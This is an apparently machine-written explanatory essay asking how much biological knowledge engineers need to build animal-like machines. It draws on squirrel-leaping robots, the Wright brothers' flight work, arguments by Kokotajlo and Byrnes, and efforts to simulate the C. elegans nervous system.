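# How much knowledge of biology is needed to build machines with animal-like competence

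## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

Most animals can cross unfamiliar ground, keep their balance, find food and escape danger. Engineers have tried for decades to build machines that do the same, often modelled on a particular animal, but the machines still fall well short. Leaping between branches is one example of what animals can do. Hunt, Jinn and colleagues (2021), in *Acrobatic squirrels learn to leap and land on tree branches without falling*, filmed free-ranging fox squirrels jumping from artificial branches to a narrow perch. In one experiment, five squirrels took off from a thin steel beam that bent almost three times as easily as any branch in the earlier trials. They missed their aim by up to about half a body length, but swung over or under the perch to recover and never fell. Over five tries they reduced the error, mainly by changing their take-off speed.

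Salto, a one-legged hopping robot from the University of California, Berkeley, has attempted something similar. Science News' *A hopping robot shows off its squirrel-like skills* reports that in 30 leaps from one plastic pipe to another, Salto caught the second pipe 25 times and ended up balanced on top of it twice. Most of the other catches ended in a swing over or under the pipe, which squirrels also do. No robot had landed and balanced on so small a target before. But the leaps took place in a laboratory, and the engineers had worked out the balancing method beforehand. Justin Yim, whose team did the work, said the robot cannot yet do what a squirrel can.

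Biologists know a good deal about how squirrels land, and far more about the nervous systems of worms, flies and rats. Is what they know about nervous systems, bodies, development and behaviour enough to guide engineers in building machines with an animal's abilities, and how much of it do engineers need? This knowledge might be sufficient but unnecessary, if engineers can build such machines another way, or necessary but still too incomplete to help.

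### What would count as success

Animal-like competence is the ability to sense, move, stay out of trouble and adapt in an unprepared physical world about as well as a given animal species does. Zador, Escola and colleagues, a group of 27 neuroscientists and AI researchers, proposed the best-known test of this in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023). In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a machine passes if a judge who converses with it cannot tell it from a person. The "embodied Turing test" replaces conversation with physical behaviour. An artificial animal, either a robot or a simulated body, passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the living one. The tasks therefore depend on the species. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees. In 2023 the group judged that no AI system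 was close to passing.

They single out three abilities that nearly all animals share. Animals engage with their surroundings by moving about and handling things for a purpose. They also behave flexibly, coping with situations they have not met before. A self-driving car, by contrast, may fail to treat a crate sliding off a lorry as dangerous unless its training included such crates. Finally, animals compute efficiently. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so it would use about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first twenty years, while training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took over 1,000 megawatt-hours. The figure for the brain excludes any energy used in evolving its design.

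Zador and colleagues propose to work upwards through the species that neuroscientists know best: worms, flies, fish, rodents and primates. The first machines would only have to approach food and avoid threats. Later ones would combine several senses, return to places they had visited, and weigh the chance of food against the risk of predators. The group suggests that once engineers have faithfully reproduced one species, adapting the system to others may be straightforward, but nobody can test this until the first species is done.

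The embodied Turing test and animal-like competence are slightly different standards. A tracked vehicle that built sound dams would be competent at dam-building but would fail the test, because no beaver moves like that. A simulated animal can pass the test without having to handle wet bark or cope with worn joints. For an engineer who wants a working machine, competence in the physical world matters more than resemblance to an animal.

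*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter test, in which a model must match the activity inside the brain as well as the behaviour. Since no two brains are identical, the model may differ from a brain by as much as one brain differs from another. The researcher records from several animals and from the model under the same conditions, chooses a measure of the distance between two sets of recordings, and compares all the animal-to-animal distances with all the model-to-animal distances. The model passes if a statistical test cannot distinguish the two groups of distances and the model's distances are not systematically larger. Some models already come close to passing for an area of the macaque brain that serves object recognition, but fall far short for an area in the frontal cortex. Feather, Khosla and colleagues concede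 that a small data set makes the test easy to pass.

An engineer may reasonably not care about the stricter test. Feather and colleagues start from the point that very different internal processes can produce the same behaviour, so a machine could do everything a squirrel does and still fail the test. A machine that outperforms the animal would also fail, because its better performance would distinguish it from the animal. Biological realism has not reliably improved performance either. Networks that imitate the electrical pulses of real nerve cells often predict behaviour less well than cruder networks, although some components borrowed from biology have helped. The test matters chiefly to someone who claims to have copied a brain and wants to know whether the copy is accurate.

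### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that it was hard, perhaps impossible, to give them the perception and movement skills of a one-year-old. This is Moravec's paradox. For example, *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) notes that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but matched people at picking out the cats in a photograph only in the 2010s. The contrast has since grown sharper. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. About a year earlier, *Physical Learning for Robotics* (Posa, 2025) had stated that robots could not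 match the dexterity of a toddler.

Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has worked on perception and movement for so long that they feel effortless, while abstract reasoning is recent and people are not very good at it. Arvind Narayanan disputes both the pattern and the explanation in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published by AI as Normal Technology. He points out that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers leave out the many tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices, because they find them uninteresting. He adds that vision was a standard example of the paradox until machines improved abruptly around 2012. His objection weakens the paradox as a forecast of what will stay difficult, but robots have still lagged at the particular things animals do well.

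### Neurons, networks and training

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and passes signals on. Most neurons do this with spikes, brief electrical pulses that they send when their combined input is strong enough. A synapse is the junction where one neuron acts on the next, usually by releasing a chemical. It can excite or inhibit the receiving cell, strongly or weakly, and experience can change its strength. Synapses can be unreliable. Zador and colleagues cite cases in which only one signal in ten gets across. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them.

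The artificial neural networks used in AI are a drastic simplification of this. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on an output. Training adjusts the weights. In a robot, such a network can serve as the controller (also called a policy), the program that turns what the robot senses into what it does. Engineers train controllers in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the controller tries out actions, and the training procedure strengthens behaviour that earns more of a numerical reward, such as points for distance walked without a fall. In imitation learning, the controller learns to reproduce recorded behaviour, such as the movements of a robot arm steered by a person.

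Much of this training takes place in a physics simulation, a program that calculates in small time steps how bodies move under gravity, contact and the force of muscles or motors. A simulated robot can fall a million times without being damaged. But the controller may learn to rely on whatever the program gets wrong about friction or soft ground.

### Five kinds of knowledge and four ways to use them

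"Knowing how an animal works" can mean several things, and a single reflex is enough to show the differences. When the head turns, the eyes turn the other way, which keeps the image on the retina still. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop on neuroscience and AI, uses this reflex as a lesson for robot builders because the brain keeps recalibrating it, for example when a person puts on new glasses.

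| Kind of knowledge | What it covers | Example from the eye reflex |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Which parts there are and how they connect | The path from the balance organs of the inner ear, through the brainstem, to the eye muscles |
| Dynamical | How the parts behave over time: strengths, delays, thresholds, chemical state | How quickly the eyes respond, and how far they turn for a given turn of the head |
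| Learning | The rules by which experience changes an animal, and the innate drives that steer those changes | Slip of the image across the retina makes the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, slowly adjust the response |
| Developmental | How a genome and an embryo produce a working body and nervous system | How growing nerve fibres reach the correct eye muscles |
| Strategy-level | What the animal does to solve the problem, stated without reference to its cells | Turn the eyes against the head by the same amount |

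The information in the last row is enough to steady a camera on a moving robot, but the learning rule is also useful if the camera must recalibrate itself after a knock.

Knowing how part of the brain is organized does not automatically tell engineers how to build a machine that does the same job. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that cells in the visual cortex form a hierarchy, in which some respond to edges at a particular angle and others combine those responses over a wider area. Computer scientists used this as a model and built separate modules for edges, shading and motion, intending to combine them into a machine that could see. *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency*, published in The Transmitter, reports that the results were brittle for decades. Yet Zador and colleagues credit the same discovery with inspiring convolutional networks, the layered image-processing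 networks behind the later breakthrough in machine vision. These networks kept the hierarchy, but engineers supplied what the finding left out by having the networks learn from examples what each layer should detect.

How much an engineer needs to know also depends on what the knowledge is for. The most demanding use is to copy a mechanism. Event cameras copy one part of the visual system, the cells that respond to sudden changes in light. The cameras' pixels report changes in brightness instead of sending complete pictures at fixed intervals. A less demanding use is to borrow a principle. Squirrels steady a landing partly by pushing harder or softer with their legs. In *Monopedal robot branch-to-branch leaping and landing inspired by squirrel balance control*, Yim (2025) applied this principle to Salto, a robot whose foot has almost no grip. This did not require knowing which of the squirrel's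 neurons were involved. In a simplified model of the robot, the added leg control allowed recovery from a 230 per cent wider range of spin.

An engineer can also take the animal's performance as a target, as the embodied Turing test does. This requires careful measurements of what the animal achieves, but not of how it does so. Finally, an engineer can use the animal as proof that something is possible, which requires hardly any biology. Fellous and colleagues call humans and animals "proofs by existence" in arguing that a body may be crucial to general intelligence. But a squirrel proves only that muscle, tendon and nerve can manage the leap, not that motors and silicon can do it at an acceptable cost.

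### Two opposed answers

One camp holds that engineers need more biology. In a personal statement in Fellous and colleagues, Anthony Zador writes that animals from ants to octopuses move and handle things far better than robots can, and that AI researchers should find out how nature solved the problems that remain hard for AI. Joe Paton, another neuroscientist at the workshop, does not believe that larger and better data sets will be enough on their own. This camp argues that evolution has already carried out an enormous search for circuits that work in the real world, and that repeating it from scratch would be wasteful. So far this is more a research programme than a result. The gap between animals and robots is real, but it does not show that biology will close it.

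The other camp expects that large networks trained on a great deal of recorded robot behaviour will be enough. A related, older view is that people can often build a thing before they understand nature's version of it. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, attributes the paradox to a shortage of data, since the web is full of text but contains very little about how it feels to scrub a pan. The company's researchers took a model already trained on many robot tasks and trained it further on household jobs such as using a key and making a peanut butter sandwich, with under nine hours of data for most tasks. The robots succeeded 52 per cent of the time on average, while a comparison model without the earlier robot training never succeeded. Benjie Holson, who had devised the challenges to be beyond the robots of the day, told Scientific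 American that he had "wildly underestimated" what such simple hardware could do.

A success rate of 52 per cent on rehearsed tasks is still far short of a squirrel's performance on an unfamiliar steel beam. But the squirrel draws on its evolutionary inheritance and a life of climbing, and the company argues that broad training on robot data can give a machine a comparable foundation. The two camps disagree about whether it can, or whether engineers must study squirrels to supply part of that foundation.

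## Birds and aeroplanes: flight before biology explained it

People who think engineers can build something before they understand nature's version of it usually cite the aeroplane. On 17 December 1903, Wilbur and Orville Wright, bicycle makers from Dayton, Ohio, flew a powered machine four times in North Carolina. The longest flight lasted 59 seconds. Nobody at the time could fully explain how birds fly. The brothers learned from birds, but much of what they needed to know came from other sources.

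### What the Wrights took from birds

Birds gave the Wright brothers confidence that people might learn to fly. In a 1909 deposition, reprinted in Smithsonian Education's *The Wright Brothers*, Wilbur said they thought it possible because thousands of creatures of very different build flew every day. Bird anatomy interested them less. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Experiments of 1899*, the only serious books they found when they first looked into flight dealt with the mechanism of bird flight, and Wilbur recalled that they let the subject drop.

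Aircraft builders also learned about balance from birds. The German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal made some two thousand glides, steadying himself by shifting his body, before a fall killed him in 1896. Wilbur Wright (1900), in the letter *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, argued that a buzzard tipped by a gust uses a more forceful method, twisting one wing tip up and the other down so that the air rolls it level again. The Wrights' gliders did the same by twisting the whole wing, so that one end met the air at a steeper angle and lifted more. The Wrights could not have learned this from ornithologists, who still disagreed about whether birds steer by shifting their weight or by moving their wings, as *An Inkling of an Idea* recounts. After watching a pigeon turn too quickly for a shift of weight to explain it, Wilbur concluded that they move their wings.

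It is less clear that the idea came from birds. The Commission's account, by the Smithsonian curator Tom Crouch, dates the general idea to June 1899. Orville first proposed gears and axles, which Wilbur thought too heavy. In July Wilbur twisted a small paper box in his hands and saw how to do without them. Wilbur's letter about buzzards came ten months later, although Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Critical Twist* notes that he had also mentioned watching birds in 1899. In a remark that the quotation page *Orville Wright* traces to a 1966 book, Orville compared learning flight from a bird to learning magic from a magician, because the details become visible once one knows the trick. Either way, the brothers used strategy-level knowledge, which required knowing what a buzzard does with its wings but nothing about its muscles or nerves.

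### Lift and engines

Wilbur's verdict on the published science of flight was that "probably ninety per cent was false". Designers did have a formula for lift, based on measurement:

Lift = k × V² × S × C

V is the wind speed in miles per hour and S is the wing area in square feet. The constant k, called the Smeaton coefficient, gives the wind's pressure on a flat surface facing it. C is the fraction of that pressure that a curved wing turns into lift at a given angle, which Lilienthal had measured. For that year's glider, Wright (1901), in *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, gave k as 0.005, the wind speed as 17 miles per hour, the area as 308 square feet and C as 0.545. With these values the formula gives about 243 pounds of lift, just enough for the glider and its pilot, but the actual lift was about a third of that.

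Much of the error came from k. NASA reports that the brothers arrived at 0.0033, close to the modern value of 0.00326. That correction alone lowers the prediction to about 160 pounds. Wilbur attributed part of the remaining gap to a wind gauge that read about 15 per cent too high and to interference between the upper and lower wings. He also suspected Lilienthal's figures, so the brothers built a wind tunnel and measured 38 model wings, each at 45 angles. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission says that by December 1901 the brothers had found Lilienthal's tables largely correct, though the curve of his wings was inefficient.

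The Wrights used a wind tunnel to measure how much lift a given shape would produce, and they could design a wing from those measurements without a theory of why it lifted. Their models included squares and half circles, so this was hardly a study of birds. The essay *brains planes blimps and algorithms*, which argues that AI resembles brains as planes resemble birds, overstates the part birds played in the tunnel work when it credits the Wrights with models of lift that explained bird flight. Biology had contributed earlier, through Lilienthal, whose book on bird flight set out the advantage of curved wings.

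Engines had meanwhile become much lighter. Octave Chanute, the engineer who introduced Wilbur's 1901 lecture, recalled that the lightest steam engine had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower fifteen years before. By 1901 the figure had fallen to 10 pounds for steam engines and between 12½ and 15 for gas engines. The Wrights needed an engine that produced at least 8 horsepower and weighed no more than 200 pounds. Simanaitis (2018) writes that no existing engine met this requirement, so they built one with their mechanic, Charlie Taylor. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, it weighed about 200 pounds and produced 16 horsepower at first, then about 12. It was therefore no more powerful for its weight than the gas engines Chanute had described two years earlier.

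By 1901, Wright considered the problems of wings and engines largely solved, with balance and steering still remaining. An 8,000-pound machine had lifted itself off the ground in the 1890s but failed because nobody could control it. A light engine was necessary but not enough. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian, had a 52-horsepower engine in 1903, more than three times as powerful as the Wrights', but his aircraft still failed. *The Wright Smithsonian Controversy* describes flimsy wing ribs and a structure that flexed too much.

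### What birds could still teach

In 1901 Wright said that what holds up a soaring bird was "not definitely known", though he was almost sure it was rising air. In another letter, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (Wright, 1905), written more than a year after the first powered flight, he was still trying to work out how much power a crow uses. He assumed that a gliding crow sinks one foot for every eight it travels. If it covers twelve feet with each wingbeat, each beat must raise it the equivalent of eighteen inches. If the crow did this while moving its wing tips less than about two feet, it would be flying on less power than any machine could. Wilbur had no measurement of the wing-tip movement, and planned to study bird flight carefully when he found the time.

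Aeroplanes soon flew faster and carried more than any bird, but they still can't do much of what a bird can. A pigeon can drop onto a ledge in a gusty street and take off again without a runway. Landing on a narrow perch is still difficult for machines, as Salto's leaps between pipes showed. A small battery-powered drone also usually has to land within the hour, while some migrating birds of similar weight fly for days without feeding.

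### Kokotajlo: why a mysterious brain is weak evidence

In January 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* used this history to dispute the common argument that machines to rival the brain must be far off because the brain is complex, efficient and poorly understood. Kokotajlo was writing about transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change society profoundly, rather than robots that move like animals.

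Kokotajlo begins with an imagined dispute between Shorty and Longs. Shorty expects AI soon, because brains are large neural networks and engineers are building ever larger ones. Longs replies that brains learn differently, from less data, and contain much that artificial networks lack. Kokotajlo then moves the dispute to the late nineteenth century, where Shorty expects flying machines once engines match the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. Longs objects that nobody knows how birds soar or keep their balance, or whether the tiny eddies between their feathers matter. Shorty was right about flight, even though most of what Longs said was true.

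Kokotajlo guessed, before seeing the data, that powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle. Figures on historical engines collected by an assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, supported the guess. Kokotajlo concludes that the decade of the first powered flight depended on engines, though insight and experiment determined who made it. For AI, he thinks the corresponding key resources are the size of a network and the length of its training. More of such a resource does not make a bad design work, but it makes a workable design easier to find, because cruder ones will do.

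He then argues that the brain would look the same even if a simple network ten times its size could do everything it does. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy and make birth harder. A longer childhood in which to learn would bring more chances of being eaten, so evolution favours built-in instincts. Evolution also tests small improvements on millions of individuals with no extra effort, and nothing in the process keeps the result easy to understand. Since the brain would be intricate whether or not a simple design would work, its intricacy is almost no evidence about whether one would.

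Kokotajlo says a valid version of the argument must show that AI needs some particular property of the brain, and that engineers will not find that property soon after they have enough of the key resource. His example is learning from little data. An AI that learned to run a company slowly would make expensive mistakes, and its skills would be out of date by the time it had them. The argument adds that decades of research had not closed the gap with the brain, and that larger networks might narrow it too slowly. He finds this a good argument but is not persuaded. He suspects that someone in 1895 could have argued just as well that flight needed a bird's energy efficiency, which proved unnecessary, or its control, which proved easier than it looked.

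The record supports his claim about the decade. The Wrights started in 1899, when engines had recently become light enough, and flew four years later. But bridge-style bracing, gliders and the practice of flying them improved over the same years, and one invention is not enough evidence to tell whether lighter engines or these other advances determined the date. To illustrate brute force, he had suggested that a very simple craft would do if engines were a hundred times more powerful for their weight. It would have a U-shaped body with rotors at the tips and a low centre of gravity. He later conceded that a low centre of gravity does not keep such a craft steady, though he stood by the general point. Extra power can make up for an inefficient wing, but it does not by itself solve balance, which the Wrights thought was the hardest problem.

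Other inventions might support a different conclusion. The key quantities in nuclear fusion, temperature and pressure, are well known, and we know from the sun that fusion works, yet progress towards fusion power stations has been slow. Kokotajlo himself calls flight weak evidence and asks for a survey of other machines with counterparts in nature.

### Byrnes: why building may be easier than understanding

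Steven Byrnes, in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, reaches a similar conclusion by another route. Kokotajlo argues that engineers may not need the brain's methods. Byrnes thinks they can copy the useful ones without understanding how neurons carry them out. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks.)

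Byrnes starts by granting that the brain may be hopeless to understand in detail. In 1996 Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to design a circuit of 37 logic gates. It worked, but partly through stray electrical effects, and it behaved differently on supposedly identical chips. Neurons have many more such side effects for evolution to exploit. About thirty neurons drive the rhythm of a lobster's stomach. Researchers have had their wiring diagram for decades and, according to a book Byrnes quotes, still cannot fully explain how the circuit works. Yet its function is simple enough that a programmer can produce a rhythm with one line of code.

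Byrnes generalises from this that any circuit that does something useful must exploit some regularity in the animal's world. People can identify that regularity and write a program that exploits it too. He is most confident of this for the neocortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain, which he regards as a fairly uniform system that learns to predict and to choose rewarding actions. He is much less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, which he thinks contain inherited instincts. An instinct might help in 500 kinds of situation and do harm in another 499. It would still be useful on balance, but there would be no simple description of its purpose for anyone to copy.

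Byrnes therefore claims that human intelligence will be easier to understand than the nervous system of a microscopic worm. A commenter objected that he was comparing a high-level account of human intelligence with a molecular account of the worm. Byrnes agreed that the human brain is obviously harder to understand when both are explained at the same level, and that a single worm behaviour, such as fleeing a predator, would be much easier to explain than human intelligence. He had meant that "human intelligence" refers to a definite list of abilities, whereas nobody can list everything a worm's nervous system does to help it survive and breed.

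For building artificial animals, the method works well on one named behaviour at a time, but an animal's competence depends heavily on inherited responses, the part Byrnes is least sure about. Another commenter suggested that going from rat to human intelligence may be easier than building the rat, because natural selection has tuned rats for a long list of survival behaviours. Byrnes disagreed about the neocortex, which he thinks does much the same calculation in both species. He expected the instincts that people have and rats lack to be hard to understand, but he does not think AGI needs them.

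### Does flight resemble competence in an open world?

The Wrights could tell at once whether they were succeeding, because they could see whether a machine stayed up and could measure the lift of one wing shape at a time in pounds. There is no comparable measure of competence in environments that haven't been prepared for the machine. The embodied Turing test changes with the species, and a robot's score on rehearsed tasks does little to predict how it will handle unexpected events, such as a crate sliding off a lorry.

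Aeroplane designers also had a formula for applying results from a small model to a full-sized wing. Engineers know the mechanics of a robot's body just as well, but they have no comparable formula for how much experience a controller needs before it can cope with whatever it meets in a forest or on a street. The closest they have is the observation that larger networks with more training tend to do better. The compute-based forecasts of AI rely on this trend, which researchers have observed on tests they chose.

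The Flyer of 1903 also differed from a bird in having a human pilot, who sensed each gust and corrected for it. Wright thought this was lucky, because people could more easily hope to equal birds in knowledge and skill than to match nature's machinery. The brothers built the wings and the engine, but the pilot's nervous system supplied much of the animal-like competence. The first aeroplane is therefore good evidence that engineers can reproduce one function of an animal without understanding the animal, but much weaker evidence that they can reproduce its sensing and adapting that way.

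Kokotajlo's test also depends on the goal. Transformative AI may not need to use data or energy as efficiently as an animal, just as an airliner does not need to be as efficient as a pigeon. A machine with animal-like competence needs at least some of both kinds of efficiency, because animals learn from a few trials and run on the energy they can carry. Critics then have to show only that these properties will be slow to develop. Byrnes told a commenter that a computer could use roughly 10,000 times as much energy as a brain before its electricity cost as much as his local minimum wage. Since a human brain uses 20 watts, that computer would use 200 kilowatts. A data centre can supply that much power, but a squirrel-sized robot could not carry a source for it.

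## The roundworm: forty years with a complete wiring diagram

*Caenorhabditis elegans*, the worm that Byrnes compared with human intelligence, is a transparent roundworm about a millimetre long. It finds food and mates, and avoids toxins and predators. It can also learn to associate a certain temperature with food, and then seek that temperature out. The adult hermaphrodite, the sex that laboratories usually study, does all this with 302 neurons, and biologists can identify the same 302 in every individual.

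In 1986 the biologist John White and his colleagues published the first connectome of any animal, a nearly complete map of the connections between these neurons. They pieced it together from electron microscope images of five worms. A large gap remained in the nerve cord along the worm's belly until *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2009) added new images and corrections. The paper describes a wiring diagram as probably necessary for understanding a nervous system, though perhaps not sufficient.

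Computers have had the power to simulate 302 neurons since at least 1986, but no simulation yet predicts what a real worm will do. A 2025 history of the attempts in Asterisk magazine sets a sensible standard for success. A simulated worm on a simulated dish should behave like a real worm, react the same way to a poke or a flash of light, and continue to do so over time.

### What the map leaves out

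A connectome does not show how strongly or how quickly one neuron acts on another, and it often does not show whether the neuron excites or inhibits. Suppose two neurons each have a synapse onto the other. If both synapses excite, activity in one neuron can keep the other going. If one excites and the other inhibits, a burst of activity tends to shut itself off. The connectome looks the same in both cases. *Whole Brain Emulation*, a review of the field on the forum LessWrong, quotes the researcher David Dalrymple, who compared a connectome to a circuit diagram with every component erased and only the wires left.

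Electron microscopes cannot supply the missing values, because they work only on dead, sliced tissue. For decades the alternative was patch clamping, in which a researcher attaches a tiny electrode to a single living cell. The practical limit is about three neurons at a time, according to Asterisk. Researchers also cannot work backwards from the worm's movements, because many different sets of neuron properties can produce the same movements (Haspel, Boyden and colleagues, 2023, *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system*).

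### The attempts from 1991 to 2012

The physicists Ernst Niebur and Paul Erdös published a biophysical model of the worm's crawling in 1991. It calculated the forces on the moving body and based the signals to the muscles on a proposed mechanism, feedback from stretch receptors along the body, rather than on recordings from neurons. In the late 1990s, two groups, in Oregon and Japan, announced more ambitious models based on White's map, but neither project made much progress.

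A project at Hiroshima University went further in 2004 by simulating the circuits that control movement. Its simulated worm responded to a virtual poke on the head and did little else. The team had the wiring but not the electrical properties of the neurons and their connections, so they used machine learning to find values that made the simulated worm respond to a poke as a real one would. Because they adjusted so many values to match one behaviour, a good fit was only weak evidence that the values matched those in a living worm.

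OpenWorm, an open-source project, grew out of a New Year's resolution that the engineer Giovanni Idili posted on Twitter in 2010. Its volunteers had fairly solid data on the worm's muscles and the physics of swimming, but very little on the strengths of its synapses or the electrical behaviour of its neurons, and had to fill in both. In 2015 Stephen Larson, who started the project with Idili, told CNN that the project was "only 20 to 30 percent of the way" there. Haspel and colleagues, who admire the project, conclude that "data was the limiting factor all along".

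Dalrymple had seen this problem early, and his project at MIT, Nemaload, was meant to measure the missing values instead of guessing them. He planned to use optogenetics, a technique for controlling genetically modified cells with light, to disturb single neurons thousands of times and record the effects on the rest. In 2011 he expected to finish within two or three years. Asked for odds, he gave 99.8 per cent that a complete functional simulation would exist by January 2020. He left the project in 2012, and later said that a million dollars of initial funding would have kept it going.

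### What OpenWorm simulates now

OpenWorm's present model contains all 302 neurons and 95 muscle cells, joined to a simulated body. OpenWorm's *DD002* (2026), the design document for the nervous system, gives each neuron an equation of this form:

C × dV/dt = sum of the currents into the cell

V is the voltage across the cell's membrane, and C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The currents flow through ion channels (pores in the membrane), through chemical synapses and through gap junctions, which join two cells electrically. Most worm neurons do not fire spikes, so the model's synapses send a signal that rises and falls smoothly with the voltage.

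The form of the equation is well established, but many of the numbers in it are placeholders. All 302 neurons have the same four types of ion channel, taken from a model of worm muscle, and every chemical synapse has the same maximum strength, 0.09 nanosiemens. A modelled neuron that detects odours therefore differs from one that drives a muscle mainly in its connections. Better numbers will be hard to find, because about 121 of the worm's 128 classes of neuron have no patch-clamp recordings to compare the model with.

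In the model's best-known demonstration, waves of muscle activity travelled from head to tail, as they do when a worm crawls forward. But the programmers supplied the rhythm by sending regular pulses of current into two motor neurons near the head and driving the head muscles directly. The pulses replaced a hypothetical central pattern generator, a neural circuit that produces a rhythm without rhythmic input. They were a stand-in, an engineered component that does a job the biological part of a model fails to do. The modelled circuit passed the wave along the body and made the muscles on the two sides alternate.

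OpenWorm's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the model's crawling has been validated against recordings of real worms from the Schafer laboratory. The target is to come within 15 per cent of the real worms on measures such as speed and the length of the body wave. However, the 2026 design document lists the programs for making this comparison among scripts that may not exist yet, so it is hard to tell how well the current model does. Another target is for the pattern of correlations between the model's neurons to correlate with measurements from living worms at above 0.5, which would account for at least a quarter of the variation. OpenWorm's *DD010* adds that the model should correctly predict the direction of the effect in at least 70 per cent of published experiments that disturb the worm. These tests are demanding for such a model, but passing them would still leave much of the worm's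 activity unexplained.

Other teams have added detail or speed, though computing power was not what held the field back. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model by Zhao and colleagues, connects neurons with realistic branching shapes to a body in a three-dimensional environment. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes BAAIWorm as a model of one kind of behaviour rather than a digital twin of the nervous system. In *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi*, Rosen, Gaurav and Yi (2026) ran a 302-neuron OpenWorm network on a brain-inspired chip, 514 to 1,211 times faster than with standard software. They checked the results against another simulation, not a worm, and used spiking neurons, which OpenWorm considers wrong for this animal.

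### Stimulating one neuron at a time

The measurements that OpenWorm uses as a target come from Andrew Leifer's laboratory at Princeton, which carried out much of what Dalrymple had proposed. For *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans* (2022, published in Nature in 2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues modified worms so that each neuron contained a light-sensitive protein for switching it on and another that glows when the cell is active. Coloured labels showed which neuron was which. The team held each worm still, activated one neuron with a brief flash every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes, and recorded the other neurons in the head.

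Experiments on 113 worms produced data on 23,427 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all the pairs in the head. In 1,314 of these pairs, or 6 per cent, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. For most of the other pairs, the data don't settle whether the second neuron responds.

Randi and colleagues then tested whether the wiring diagram could have predicted the results. They simulated the network, taking the strength of each connection from the anatomy and its sign (excitatory or inhibitory) from the genes active in each cell. Directly connected neurons were more likely to respond to each other, and responses became rarer the more connections a signal had to cross. Across all pairs, though, the simulation's predictions were worse than predicting the average response every time (R² was below zero). When the team adjusted the strengths and signs to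 fit the data, without adding connections, the predictions improved but were still poor.

Some errors came from the signs of connections, meaning whether one neuron excites or inhibits another. For example, the neuron AFD has the molecular machinery to inhibit its partner AIY, but in living worms AFD excites AIY. Other errors involved signals that reached neurons with no direct connection to the one the team had stimulated.

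### Signals without wires

Neuropeptides, short chains of amino acids that neurons release as signals, probably carry many of these messages. A neuron can release neuropeptides away from its synapses, from packets called dense-core vesicles. The peptides drift through the fluid between cells and act on any neuron with a matching receptor. No wire joins the two cells, so electron microscope images don't show that one signals the other.

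Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023) drafted a map of this "wireless" network by working out which neurons make each peptide, which have the receptors for it, and which are close enough to receive it. OpenWorm, which plans to add the network to its model, counts 31,479 possible interactions, but a matching peptide and receptor show only that a signal could pass.

The atlas provides evidence that some do. The neuron RID has only a few, weak outgoing connections, and none lead directly to three types of sensory neuron, URX, ADL and AWB. Yet all three responded strongly when the researchers stimulated RID, and all three have receptors for peptides that RID makes. In mutant worms that cannot release dense-core vesicles properly, the responses shrank or disappeared.

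Neuroscientists usually thought of neuropeptides as slow signals that make other cells more or less excitable over minutes, but these responses came within seconds, much as they do at ordinary synapses. Across the atlas, 53 of the 1,314 reliable pairs responded in normal worms but clearly failed to respond in the mutants. That is a minimum, because the test misses any pair that also communicates through synapses. The mutation also disrupts other messengers, such as dopamine, so peptides may not account for every case.

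### Does the wiring matter after all?

Two later papers from Leifer's laboratory seem to give opposite answers. In *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network* (2024; published in PRX Life in 2025), Dvali, Seguin and colleagues sorted the 188 neurons in the head into modules, groups with similar patterns of connection, once using the wiring diagram and once using the atlas of signals. The wiring gave 20 modules and the signals gave six. The two groupings mostly didn't match, scoring about 0.1 on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance.

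The main exception was the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, whose neurons form a separate group in both maps and have only two synaptic links to the rest of the nervous system. The best-connected neurons also differed. Only one left-right pair, AVEL and AVER, which helps the worm move backwards, was among the hubs of both networks.

The other paper, *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, found that the wiring matters a great deal. Matthew Creamer and colleagues fitted a simple model to part of the atlas. In outline:

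x(t + 1) = W × x(t) + stimulus + noise

Here x(t) lists the activity of every neuron at time t, and W is a table of connection strengths. The researchers set every strength to zero except where the connectome has a synapse, and fitted the rest to data. Real responses vary from worm to worm, which limits how well any model can predict them. The model scored 92 per cent of that limit on worms whose data had not been used for fitting. Null networks, which are scrambled copies of the wiring with the same number of connections, did much worse. Adding connections that the real worm lacks did not improve the score.

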